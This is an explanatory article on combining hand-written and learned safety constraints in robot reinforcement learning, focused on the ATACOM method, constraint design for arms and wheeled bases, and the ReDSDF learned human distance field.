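# Combining hand-specified and learned safety constraints in reinforcement learning for robots

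## Safety constraints in robot reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical score for each outcome, and gradually shifts toward actions that score well. On a real robot arm, trying a fast swing can drive a joint into its mechanical stop or hit someone. Researchers therefore add safety constraints, which are conditions the robot must meet regardless of the score. An engineer can write some of them down from the robot's data sheet, such as the range of each joint. Others, such as those on the distance between the arm and a moving human body, have no convenient formula and must be learned from data. A robot that works near people needs both kinds. In 2021, a group around the Technical University of Darmstadt introduced ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), a method that can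 enforce both together.

### An arm, a cup and a person

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) test ATACOM on a task in which a robot shares a workspace with a person. The person is at a table, looking at a phone and reaching for an orange. The robot, a TIAGo++ with wheels and two arms, has to carry a cup of water to a goal point, keep the cup upright and avoid touching anyone.

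The state s is everything the controller uses at one moment: the arm's joint angles, the goal and the person's pose. The action a is the next command, such as a velocity for each joint. The policy π is the rule that turns a state into an action, usually a neural network. The reward r scores each step. In this group's arm tasks, it decreases as the distance from the goal, the orientation error and the size of the command increase. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an attempt, or episode, written E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

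To learn which actions earn reward, the policy has to try actions with unknown outcomes, usually by drawing them at random around its current best guess. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a plain-language account by ATACOM's developers, says that learning agents are hard to deploy in the real world because a random action that breaks a constraint on a robot often leads to a major system failure. Training takes many random actions. The cup policy trained for 2 million steps in simulation. At 30 commands a second, the rate in the same paper's reaching tasks, that would take more than 18 hours of continuous motion on a real arm.

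### Three ways to state a limit

A constraint function k(s) expresses a safety requirement as a number that is positive when the state s violates the requirement and zero or negative otherwise. For a joint with angle q and upper limit q_max, k = q − q_max. To keep the arm away from the person, one might use k = 0.15 − d, where d is the distance in metres between the arm and the person's body and 0.15 is an illustrative margin. The safe set contains the states in which every constraint function is zero or negative.

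A constrained Markov decision process is the standard mathematical frame for such problems. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, the reward, the discount factor and the constraint functions. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The frame leaves open what it takes to keep a constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set three demands side by side:

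- a budget B on expected total cost, E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ)] ≤ B, where the cost c is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones;
- a limit η on the probability of violation, P(k(sₜ) > 0) ≤ η at each step t;
- a per-step constraint, k(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

(Günster and colleagues write the budget with k itself. Wachi and colleagues require a cost between 0 and 1, which is the safer choice, because with a raw k a long stretch deep inside the safe set could offset a collision.)

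Suppose two policies carry the cup in episodes of 500 steps. The first touches the person for 50 consecutive steps in one episode out of a hundred. The second touches the person for one step in every second episode. Both average half an unsafe step per episode, so with c = 1 for each unsafe step and no discounting, they use the same amount of the budget, even though the second policy touches the person in fifty times as many episodes.

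The chance of at least one violation in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps keeps that chance at or below 1%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a probability limit with a budget, which is more cautious and makes the problem easier to solve. But a policy can meet the 1% limit and still exceed the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. It also matters whether a probability limit applies to each step or to the whole episode. A 0.1% risk at each of 500 steps, if the steps are independent, gives a 39% chance of at least one violation.

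A per-step constraint must hold at every step, so safe steps cannot offset a violation. A robot in an unpredictable environment cannot guarantee this. Günster and colleagues concede that they cannot enforce such a constraint in a stochastic environment, so they limit the probability of violating it instead. Any claim that a method satisfies a per-step constraint depends on assumptions about the robot's model, its sensors and how other things in the room move.

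### Damage on the way to a safe policy

Methods that set a cost budget mostly learn about cost the way they learn about reward, through trial and error. The widely used Lagrangian method maximises reward minus λ times cost, and raises the weight λ while the measured cost exceeds the budget. In the cup task, λ rises after the arm has hit something. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that this approach implicitly assumes the agent learns safety by experiencing violations. Setting the budget to zero makes the requirement on the finished policy stricter but doesn't change how the agent learns, so it can still violate the constraint during training.

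Safe exploration is the stricter aim of satisfying the constraints throughout training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) defines it through the sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂, … that a learning algorithm produces. Every policy in the sequence, including the early ones that perform poorly, must satisfy k(s) ≤ 0 at every state on every trajectory.

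In recent work on constraints expressed as budgets, Mestres and colleagues restrict each policy update so that a policy that starts out safe stays nearly safe. With high probability, the constraint violation of every later policy stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and on a sampling error, which shrinks with more trial runs. This improves on methods that guarantee safety only at the end of training. However, the guarantee still concerns an average or a probability over episodes, and it weakens as the number of updates rises. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their practical implementation, which trained policies in simulation for a humanoid and a small drone, does not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

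Being safe on average is not enough for a robot arm working next to a person, because one blow to the head is unacceptable even if the other ninety-nine runs are clean, and a broken gearbox ends the training. Liu and colleagues list three reasons to let a policy keep changing after deployment instead of training it only in simulation: simulators are imperfect, parts wear out and sensors fail. The slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, by ATACOM's first author Puze Liu, report that a policy for hitting a puck succeeded 86% of the time in simulation, 12% when transferred directly to the robot and 71% after fine-tuning. The paper on the cup experiment describes training a real arm from scratch as impractical, because it would take too long, somebody would have to reset the scene after each episode, and random commands may be a problem for the actuators.

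### The robot's model and the safety filter

To keep a per-step constraint, the controller has to know what an action will do to k before the arm moves. That takes a model. The ATACOM papers mostly use a control-affine one:

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u

Here ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control, f(s) is the rate of change without any control, and G(s) gives the effect of the control. Both f and G can be nonlinear, as long as u enters linearly. For the joint angles of an arm under ideal velocity control, f is zero and G is the identity matrix, since the joints move as commanded. A wheeled robot with heading θ, forward speed v and turning rate ω follows ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ and θ̇ = ω, and no choice of v and ω moves it sideways. Robots under torque control also fit this form if the state includes the joint velocities.

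The chain rule then gives the rate at which a constraint function changes:

k̇ = J(s)f(s) + J(s)G(s)u

J(s) is the row of partial derivatives of k. The term J(s)f(s) is the constraint drift, the change in k that the robot's control does not cause. Suppose the person's hand is 0.40 m from a stationary arm and approaches at 0.5 m/s. With the margin of 0.15 m, k is −0.25 and rises by 0.5 per second, so the robot has half a second, or about 15 commands at 30 per second, before the constraint fails. The term J(s)G(s)u is the control's effect on k. Because this term is linear in u, a computer can use ordinary matrix algebra to find which controls limit the rise in k. The calculation assumes that the hand's velocity is known or estimated, and the cup experiment made that assumption explicitly.

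A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and changes unsafe actions into safe ones. Cao and colleagues divide it into a monitor that computes a safety margin for the current state and perhaps the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) argues that such a filter is still necessary because constraints on expected cost cannot guarantee that each action is safe. According to the survey, the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback in case the optimisation fails. ATACOM maps every action the policy proposes to a motion that satisfies the constraints, without using a separate fallback policy.

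A state can satisfy a safety constraint now and still lead to a violation later. In the Robohub account's example, prey evades each predator at every step while the pack closes in around it. Günster and colleagues therefore distinguish safe states, where the constraint k(s) ≤ 0 holds now, from feasible states, from which the policy keeps k(s) ≤ 0 forever.

### Formulas and data

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a closed-form expression, from implicit ones, which require a learned function because the system is too complex for an accurate formula.

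A joint limit can be written down explicitly, but the outline of a person reaching for an orange is hard to write down in a useful form. An engineer can cover arm and body with spheres and compute the distances between them, but the computation grows quadratically with the number of spheres, and the paper on the cup experiment describes the approach as infeasible for shapes as complex as a human. Spills are even harder to specify. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses an arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks up the bottom of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even if none has fallen yet. Nobody has a short formula for the set of states in which a spill is unavoidable, although anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph. Günster and colleagues also note that designing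 and validating constraints takes expertise, and that long-term requirements are hard to foresee.

Learning every constraint from data is no better. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) argue that joint limits and obstacle geometry are easy to enforce directly, while a policy that has to learn them from demonstrations may need an unreasonable amount of data. Even with enough data, training only on safe demonstrations doesn't formally guarantee that the policy will be safe. If the robot learns from violations instead, it has to hit its joint stops to learn limits that are already in the manufacturer's manual. In the 2022 cup paper, Liu and colleagues supplied their own constraints to a comparison method that was meant to learn them, because they considered that learning problem very challenging. It is more sensible to specify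 what somebody already knows about the robot and learn the rest from data.

### Data before training and data during it

Data can shape a constraint before the policy starts to train. In the cup task, a neural network trained beforehand computes the distance from any point in space to the person's body in its current pose. Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier on observations labelled safe or failed. Liu and colleagues (2024) also name demonstrations as a source of prior knowledge. The constraint then stays fixed while the policy learns, and the failures in the data can be minor ones, such as sweets spilled on a table. However, the data may not cover every situation the robot meets, and Nakamura and colleagues say that any assurance from their method holds only with respect to the data behind it.

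Alternatively, the robot can refine the constraint during policy training, using the violations it encounters, as in Günster and colleagues' extension of ATACOM. Designers then don't have to anticipate every hazard, but some violations have to happen first, which is far more acceptable in a simulator or with a padded obstacle than with a person. Learning can also become unstable, because each time the constraint changes, the same policy output produces a different motion.

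### ATACOM from 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Liu, Tateo and colleagues, in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, introduced the method for known constraints on variables that the robot controls directly, and tested it in simulation.
- September 2022: Liu and colleagues extended it to control-affine robots and moving obstacles, and combined joint limits with learned distances to a human body.
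- 2024: Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ROSCOM*, developed a robust variant for stochastic constraint manifolds, based on value at risk, a quantile of the possible loss.
- April 2024: Liu and colleagues analysed the method's safety under disturbances and fine-tuned a policy on a real air-hockey robot, in work that IEEE Transactions on Robotics published in 2025.
- September 2024: Günster and colleagues dropped the requirement that constraints exist in advance and learned them, with their uncertainty, alongside the policy.
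- May 2025: Tölle and colleagues placed ATACOM behind robot foundation models, large policies that carry out many tasks from text commands.
- June 2026: Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, gave each agent in a group its own constraint-manifold controller beneath a learned policy that sets subgoals.
- July 2026: Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the method so that it restricts only actions that move toward a constraint, which sped up learning in most of their simulated tasks.

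## Writing constraints by hand

An engineer writing a constraint has to turn a requirement such as "the elbow must not hit the table" into a function k(s) that a computer can evaluate and differentiate many times a second. The controller relies on the derivatives J(s), so Liu and colleagues assume in their 2024 analysis of ATACOM that every constraint function has continuous first derivatives.

An engineer can set joint limits tighter than the manufacturer's to shrink the workspace or make the movements smoother (*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, 2020).

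### From a requirement to a function

Keeping a joint within its range requires two constraints, q − q_max for the upper limit and q_min − q for the lower limit. Their slopes with respect to q are 1 and −1.

A limit on where part of the arm may be in the room takes one more step, because the controller commands joints. Forward kinematics, the formula that turns joint angles into the position of a point on the arm, closes the gap. Suppose the shoulder is 0.4 m above the table, the upper arm is 0.4 m long, and q is its angle above the horizontal. The elbow's height is then 0.4 + 0.4 sin q. If the elbow must stay at least 0.2 m above the table,

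k(q) = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.4 sin q) = −0.2 − 0.4 sin q

and the slope is −0.4 cos q. With the upper arm horizontal, k is −0.2 m, and lowering the arm at 0.5 rad/s raises k by 0.2 m/s. The limit is at q = −30°. In a real arm several joints move the elbow, so the slope becomes a row of numbers, one for each joint.

For self-collision, the engineer can put spheres around two parts of the robot, with radii r₁ and r₂ and centres p₁ and p₂, and add a margin m:

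k(q) = r₁ + r₂ + m − ‖p₁(q) − p₂(q)‖

The slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* list simple computation and a distance that is defined everywhere as advantages of spheres and cylinders, and non-smoothness as a drawback. For example, a single "nearest distance" function has a corner wherever the nearest pair of parts changes. Using a separate function for each pair avoids these corners but makes the list of constraints longer.

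Requirements that contain an "or" are more awkward. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a typical constraint for a simulated pole balanced on a cart, which requires the pole to be either far from its goal angle or moving slowly. This can be written as the smaller of two constraint functions, which is negative whenever either function is, but the result has a corner where the two are equal. A smooth alternative is a speed limit that stays low near the goal and rises gradually farther away.

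For a robot arm, the same list includes limits on joint angles, velocities and accelerations, and constraints against contact with itself or obstacles. Which of these need a function k(s) depends on what the controller commands. If it commands velocities, a velocity limit is a bound on the action, and the software can clip the command. If it commands accelerations, the velocity is part of the state, and the limit needs a constraint function, k(s) = q̇ − v_max.

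### The air hockey arm and the TIAGo

The air hockey robot is a KUKA iiwa arm with seven joints, which holds a mallet and hits a puck across a table. Liu and colleagues wrote 21 constraints for it:

| Requirement | Constraint functions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every joint stays within its range | qᵢ − qᵢ,max and qᵢ,min − qᵢ for seven joints | 14 |
| The mallet stays between the two long sides of the table | y − y_max and y_min − y | 2 |
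| The mallet stays off one end of the table | x_min − x | 1 |
| The mallet stays at the height of the playing surface | z − z_max and z_min − z | 2 |
| The wrist and the elbow stay above the table | z′_min − z_wrist and z′_min − z_elbow | 2 |

(The paper's main text names the shoulder instead of the wrist, but its appendix and the slides both name the wrist.) The x position is limited only at the near end, presumably because the arm cannot reach the far end. All of these constraints are explicit. Because the table is flat and rectangular, five planes are enough to confine the mallet, and nobody had to collect data to find them.

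The table and shelf tasks in the 2022 TIAGo++ experiments have 34 constraints each. Nine are learned, one for each of nine points spread along the moving arm. They keep the points away from the furniture, using distances from a pre-trained network, as in the cup task. The other 25 keep the arm off the floor, away from the robot's own body and within its joint ranges. A TIAGo arm has seven joints, so 14 of these 25 are probably joint limits, two per joint, which would leave 11 for the floor and the body. Some of those 11 may also use learned distances, because in a talk on these experiments, Liu and colleagues show the robot's own body as a distance field in the task with the person.

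Even the nine learned constraints are partly hand-written. Each has the form

kᵢ(q) = δᵢ − d(pᵢ(q))

where d is the network's distance. An engineer chose the nine points, set the margins δᵢ and supplied the forward kinematics pᵢ(q). A part of the arm far from all nine points has no protection, however accurate the network is.

### A wheeled base cannot move sideways

The wheeled robot described earlier has a differential drive: two driven wheels on one axle, which it turns at different speeds to steer. With q = (x, y, θ) and u = (v, ω), its equations become q̇ = G(q)u with

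```
         | cos θ   0 |
G(q)  =  | sin θ   0 |
         |   0     1 |
```

The condition that the robot cannot move sideways, ẋ sin θ − ẏ cos θ = 0, does not belong in the list of constraints, because every choice of v and ω already meets it. Multiplying the row (sin θ, −cos θ, 0) by G(q) gives (0, 0). Adding the condition would therefore add a row of zeros, and the matrix algebra used to find a safe control requires independent, nonzero rows for the limits that the robot has reached. The condition also restricts velocities without ruling out any position. A car cannot slide sideways into a parking space, for example, but it can still get there with a few turns of the wheel.

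With the restriction in G(q), the controller also has a true picture of what the base can do about an obstacle. Let n be the unit vector from the obstacle to the robot, and let k be a safety radius minus the distance between them. Then

J(q)G(q) = (−(n_x cos θ + n_y sin θ), 0)

The second entry is zero because turning on the spot doesn't move the centre of the axle. The first entry is also zero when the obstacle is exactly alongside, and at that instant no control changes k, even if the constraint is at its limit. A common remedy in mobile robotics is to measure the distance from a point some way ahead of the axle. With the point 0.2 m ahead, a turning rate of 1 rad/s moves it sideways at 0.2 m/s, so at least one of the two controls always affects k. The engineer then has to widen the radius until a circle around the new point covers the whole base.

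### Position limits under acceleration control

Both arms above take velocity commands, so a command changes the joint angle, and with it k, directly. Many robots take accelerations or torques instead. Then the state is (q, q̇), and for an upper joint limit k = q − q_max the rate of change is

k̇ = q̇

The control u = q̈ doesn't appear in the time derivative of k. In the control-affine model, J = (1, 0), G is the column (0, 1), and JG = 0. Suppose a joint is 0.02 rad from its limit, moves toward it at 1 rad/s and can brake at 5 rad/s². The joint satisfies k ≤ 0, but it needs v²/2a = 0.1 rad to stop, so it will overshoot the limit by 0.08 rad whatever the controller does.

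The repair is to limit the speed of approach according to the distance that remains. Choose a continuous, strictly increasing function ζ with ζ(0) = 0 and replace k ≤ 0 with

k*(q, q̇) = ζ(k) + k̇ ≤ 0

When k is well below zero, ζ(k) is negative and k is allowed to rise, but at k = 0 it is not. In the simplest case, ζ(k) = βk with β in units of 1/s, the condition is k̇ ≤ −βk. Then k(t) ≤ k(0)e^(−βt), so a joint that starts inside its range can approach the limit but never cross it. The starting state must also satisfy the new condition, which rules out a joint that is already moving too fast.

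The control now enters, because differentiating k* brings in the acceleration:

k̇* = ζ′(k)k̇ + k̈

For the joint limit, k̈ is q̈, which the controller commands. For a nonlinear function such as the elbow height, k̈ also contains terms with the square of the joint velocity, which count as drift. Such a function k needs continuous second derivatives.

If β = 2 per second and a joint is 0.1 rad from its limit, then k = −0.1 and ζ(k) = −0.2, so the joint may approach the limit at no more than 0.2 rad/s. At that speed, k* is zero and must not rise, which requires 2q̇ + q̈ ≤ 0. The joint must therefore brake at 0.4 rad/s² or more. At 0.05 rad from the limit, the maximum speed is 0.1 rad/s and the minimum braking at that speed is 0.2 rad/s², half the earlier values.

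A motor that can brake at 5 rad/s² will manage this easily. It could stop within 0.1 rad from 1 rad/s, so at that distance the constraint limits the joint to a fifth of the speed that would be physically safe. Raising β lets the joint move faster but requires harder braking. With β = 20 per second, the joint may approach at 2 rad/s from the same distance and must then brake at 40 rad/s², which the motor cannot do, although the constraint would still look correct on paper.

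A joint on the edge of the condition at speed v has to brake at βv, which is greatest at the joint's top speed, so a single joint is safe if β·v_max ≤ a_max. With a top speed of 1.5 rad/s and braking of 5 rad/s², β can be at most about 3.3 per second. One could also choose ζ so that the permitted speed at a distance d from the limit is √(2ad). This requires constant braking a, but the curve's slope becomes infinite at the limit, so the curve has to be rounded off there.

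The first ATACOM paper already contained this repair, written as k + Kk̇ ≤ 0, where K is a time, so K = 0.5 s corresponds to β = 2 per second. Liu and colleagues treat the velocity limit similarly in that paper. As a joint nears its top speed, the acceleration they allow falls in proportion to the speed still available, reaching zero at the limit.

Constraints are harder to write for a drone because it must tilt before it can move sideways, which adds a step between the control and its distance from a wall. For a simulated quadrotor, Liu and colleagues keep the height within bounds by limiting height plus a constant times vertical speed, which is the repair described above. For the side walls, they limit the drone's tilt based on its distance from the wall. They call designing a valid constraint that respects the actuators' limits a challenging problem, and they leave the general problem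 open in their closing discussion. The rule for a single joint doesn't solve it, since stopping a robot arm's elbow involves several joints, and the available braking changes with the arm's pose and load.

### Obstacles that move

When the constraint involves something the robot doesn't control, the state splits into two parts, the robot's own q and the obstacle's z. For an obstacle at z and a safety distance η,

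k(q, z) = η − ‖q − z‖

Differentiating with respect to both parts gives

k̇ = J_q f(q) + J_q G(q)u + J_z ż

The last term is the obstacle's contribution to the constraint drift. For this distance function it equals n·ż, where n is again the unit vector from obstacle to robot, so only the obstacle's velocity along the line between them matters. An obstacle moving at 1 m/s at 60° to that line approaches at 0.5 m/s. Once k reaches zero, the robot has to retreat along the line at 0.5 m/s or more. A robot with a top speed of 0.4 m/s cannot do this, so the engineer should have chosen a larger η or a constraint that reacts earlier.

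The formula for k is the same for stationary and moving obstacles, but any error in the measured ż carries directly into the drift. With acceleration control, k* already contains the obstacle's velocity, so its derivative also requires the obstacle's acceleration, which is hard to measure when the obstacle is a person's hand.

### Equality constraints

Some tasks require a quantity to stay at one value. A robot that wipes a table has to keep its hand on the surface, which gives an equality constraint l(q) = 0, where l is the height of the hand minus the height of the table. This constraint removes one direction of motion, so an arm with seven joints has six left to explore. The 2024 analysis by Liu and colleagues requires that there are fewer equalities than state variables and that the control can change each of them independently. Under acceleration control, l + Kl̇ = 0 replaces l = 0,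 for the same reason as before.

Writing z ≤ z₀ and z ≥ z₀ as two inequalities doesn't give the same result. Both would always be at their limits, with exactly opposite slopes, so the rows would no longer be independent. A band of nonzero thickness works because the mallet can touch only one edge at a time. The 2021 air hockey simulation with the seven-joint arm used an equality to hold the mallet on the table, while the later version, which ran on the real arm, uses the two height limits listed in the table above. The band also leaves room for a real arm's small tracking errors.

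### Checks on a written constraint

According to the slides, engineers need to verify constraints carefully for each task. Units are the quickest thing to check. Of the 21 air hockey constraints, 14 are in radians and seven in metres, so a margin of 0.05 means about three degrees for the first group and five centimetres for the second. The two terms in ζ(k) + k̇ must have the same unit, and a β tuned per control step instead of per second will be wrong by a factor of the control frequency.

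The engineer can check the gradient by moving each joint slightly in software and comparing the change in k with the formula for J. To catch a reversed sign, the engineer can confirm that k is positive for a posture known to be unsafe. The gradient must also be nonzero wherever a correction may be needed. The elbow constraint has zero slope when the upper arm points straight up, but this is harmless because the elbow is then as far from the table as it can be. At the limit, J(s)G(s) must be nonzero. The engineer can also check for zero slope beyond the limit. Liu and colleagues give the example k(s) = 1 − s², which forbids the region between −1 and 1. Its slope is zero at s = 0, so a system pushed there by a disturbance gets no correction in either direction.

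Braking has to be checked for the worst case, with the robot at top speed, carrying its heaviest load and approaching the limit from the least favourable pose. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* builds this kind of check into the action. At every step, the method computes the range of accelerations that keeps every joint within its limits and maps the network's output, a number between −1 and 1 for each joint, into that range.

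Finally, at least one state has to satisfy all the constraints. Constraints that are reasonable individually can be impossible to satisfy together, for instance if the minimum height of the wrist is more than the arm can reach with the mallet on the table. One valid pose proves that the safe set isn't empty, but the set can still consist of separate regions. The constraint cos(4s₁) + s₂² − 0.8 ≤ 0, another example from the 2024 analysis, produces a row of them. Even with more training, a robot that starts in one region can't reach a goal in another without breaking the constraint.

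## Learning constraints from data before training

When nobody can write a formula for k(s), a neural network can take its place. As with a written constraint, the controller needs an output with the right sign and a slope that shows how each control changes that output. The reliability of both depends on the training data. For the shape of a body, the data are measured distances, and for an accident such as a spill, they are images that a person has labelled. For a rule that an expert follows without stating it, the data may be only recordings of the expert at work.

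### A distance field for a moving body

A signed distance field gives the distance from any point p to an object's surface, with negative values inside the object. For a ball with centre c and radius r, the formula is ‖p − c‖ − r. A person's surface has no such formula and changes shape with every movement. In *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, ReDSDF, to compute the distance instead. ReDSDF supplies the learned distances in the cup, table and shelf tasks.

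The training data come from computer models, so producing them doesn't require a person near a moving robot. For the human body, the group took 10,000 poses from AMASS, a large collection of recorded human movements, and used SMPL, a standard body model, to turn each pose into a surface made of small triangles. The procedure moves a point from the middle of a triangle outward or inward along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. A point moved 5 cm outward is usually 5 cm from the body, so that distance becomes its label. Zhang's (2022) master's thesis, *Learning Geometric Constraints for Safe Robot Interactions*, which underlies much of this work, gives example distances from 10 cm inside the surface to 50 cm outside, closely spaced near the skin.

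The label is wrong if the moved point ends up closer to another part of the body, which can easily happen in an armpit. For every new point, the procedure finds the nearest original surface point and discards the new point if it was moved from a different one. This leaves fewer examples around hands and other intricate parts, so the remaining ones are given more weight. If only two of a surface point's five examples remain, each has a weight of 5/2. According to Zhang, 80,000 points per pose remain for training, or 800 million in all.

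The network takes the query point's position relative to the person's pelvis and 63 numbers for the rotations of the body's joints, so one network covers every pose. For the TIAGo++ robot, the group trained a similar network that takes eight joint values, one for the torso and seven for an arm. This model leaves out the arm that the controller is moving, because otherwise every point on that arm would count as a collision. Mirroring the field gives the distances for the other side.

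### What the regularization adds

The examples reach only about half a metre from the surface. Farther out, an ordinary network would extrapolate, and its output could be badly wrong. ReDSDF blends the network's estimate f with a much simpler distance:

d(p, z) = (1 − σ) f(p, z) + σ‖p − c‖

σ = sigmoid(α(‖p − c‖ − ρ))

Here z is the person's pose and c is the centre of the body. The weight σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the point moves away from c. It reaches one half at distance ρ, and α controls how abruptly it changes. The network sets both α and ρ, with ρ confined between 0.5 and 1.5 m. With ρ = 1.5 m and α = 16 per metre, σ is below 0.01 at 1.2 m from the centre and above 0.99 at 1.8 m. With α = 6 per metre, the values are 0.14 and 0.86.

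Far from the person, the field thus treats them as a single point, which overstates the distance to an outstretched arm. If a hand is 0.8 m from the pelvis and a robot is 2 m from the pelvis in the same direction, the true distance is 1.2 m, but the field gives nearly 2 m. Overestimating the distance is the dangerous kind of error, but both values are far above the constraint's threshold of 0.10 m. The benefit is a smooth field that slopes in a sensible direction throughout the room.

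Training minimises a loss with three terms. The first is the weighted squared error between the predicted distances and their labels. The second compares the slope of the field with the surface normal, so the network learns which way the distance increases as well as how large it is. The third, 0.02ρ², is the regularization in the method's name. It keeps ρ small, so the simple distance takes over as close to the body as the data allow. Zhang reports that without this term, the transition moves far outward and the network overfits.

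### Accuracy and speed

The paper on ReDSDF judges the quality of the fields only by eye. The numbers are in the thesis. On human movements that were not in the training data, the root-mean-square error was 0.00499, and for the TIAGo++ it was 0.00414. Zhang gives no unit, but elsewhere describes the field's 0.1 level as 10 cm, so the errors are probably about 5 mm and 4 mm. The thesis also compares ReDSDF with two earlier neural distance models on static objects. On the same assumption about units, the errors in millimetres are:

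| Object | ECoMaNN | DeepSDF | ReDSDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 24.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Sofa | 14.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Human in one pose | 8.3 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

ReDSDF has exactly the same error for the static human as for the moving one, so the static-human row may not be a fair comparison. DeepSDF is about as accurate as ReDSDF on the furniture. ReDSDF's main advantages are that it also handles changing poses and gives reasonable values far from the surface.

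With a root-mean-square error of 5 mm, up to 1% of the test points could still be wrong by 5 cm or more. A larger share would push the root-mean-square error above 5 mm. Those points could all lie around one hand. A safety margin should depend on the largest error near the surface, which neither the paper nor the thesis reports.

The ReDSDF distance field is fast enough for control. At 60 commands a second, the controller has 16.7 milliseconds per command. On a 2020-era graphics card, Liu and colleagues computed the distances for 132 points on the robot's two arms in 3.27 milliseconds, compared with 5.79 milliseconds for a model made of 30 spheres. Adding query points also takes less extra computation with ReDSDF than with the spheres, because its computation grows linearly with the number of points.

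The same paper tests both models in a controller that pushes each point away from nearby surfaces. The simulated robot had to reach targets with both hands without hitting itself. With the controllers tuned to put the task first, the robot collided in 7 of 1,000 runs with ReDSDF and 49 with spheres. With cautious tuning, neither version collided, but the success rate was 73.2% with ReDSDF and 38.3% with spheres. The spheres also made the robot jitter, because the push changes direction suddenly whenever a different sphere becomes the nearest.

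### From a distance to a constraint

Query points on the robot, such as the nine in the table and shelf tasks, turn a distance field into constraints on the joint angles q. The ATACOM papers call them points of interest. For a point at pᵢ(q) with threshold δᵢ, and a person in pose z, the constraint is

kᵢ(q, z) = δᵢ − d(pᵢ(q), z) ≤ 0

Suppose a point on the forearm is 0.25 m from the person and the threshold is 0.10 m. Then k = 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the constraint holds with 15 cm to spare.

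The chain rule gives the slope with respect to the joints:

∂kᵢ/∂q = −(∇ₚd)ᵀ ∂pᵢ/∂q

Automatic differentiation of the network gives the first factor, ∇ₚd, which points in the direction in which the distance grows fastest. Near a body, this is straight away from it. The second factor comes from the kinematics and describes how each joint moves the point. If turning the shoulder moves the forearm point straight toward the person by 0.5 m per radian, the shoulder's entry in ∂k/∂q is +0.5. At 1 rad/s, the point uses up its 15 cm in 0.3 seconds, or nine commands at 30 per second. A joint that moves the point parallel to the person's skin has an entry of zero, so this constraint does not limit it.

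The person's movement adds the drift term −(∂d/∂z)ż. The network can also compute ∂d/∂z, but this slope with respect to pose may be less accurate because the loss directly trains only the slope with respect to position. Zhang avoids the term by treating the person as stationary during each control step. Liu and colleagues include it in their 2022 version of ATACOM.

The points cover only part of the arm. A true distance cannot change by more than the distance moved, so if no part of the arm is more than 8 cm from a query point, a threshold of 0.10 m guarantees a gap of just 2 cm for the whole arm. The thesis therefore offers an alternative, in which spheres of radius rᵢ enclose the arm and the query points are their centres:

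kᵢ(q, z) = δᵢ + rᵢ − d(pᵢ(q), z) ≤ 0

With a radius of 0.08 m, the same reading of 0.25 m gives k = −0.07. A few spheres can cover an arm that would otherwise need many surface points, so there are fewer constraints to process.

These constraints measure the gap at one instant. As the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, they don't account for the robot's speed or how quickly it can brake or turn. A robot under acceleration control still needs the correction ζ(k) + k̇ ≤ 0. The dissertation also notes that an exact signed distance is differentiable almost everywhere. The exceptions outside the body are points equally far from two places on the surface, such as the midpoint between a person's arm and torso. A network smooths over these points, and its slope there may point toward neither surface.

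ReDSDF also depends on accurate measurements of the person. If the tracking system places the pelvis 5 cm too far away, the whole field shifts by 5 cm. Liu and colleagues say that safety requires perfect perception, for example from motion capture. The 63 pose numbers don't describe the person's build or finger positions, and the body model leaves out anything the person is holding. For objects without a ready-made model, the procedure estimates surface normals from measured points. According to Zhang, this estimation works poorly on thin walls.

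### Distance fields in 2026

ReDSDF models the whole articulated body with one network, which has to learn how the joints move the surface. Because the robot's kinematics are known, it can be simpler to train one field for each rigid link. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) uses a model of this kind from 2024. Forward kinematics positions the links, and the smallest distance from them to a set of points on the other object determines whether there is a collision. The training data doesn't need to cover different poses, since each link keeps its shape. A human body is harder to split up this way because the skin bends at the joints.

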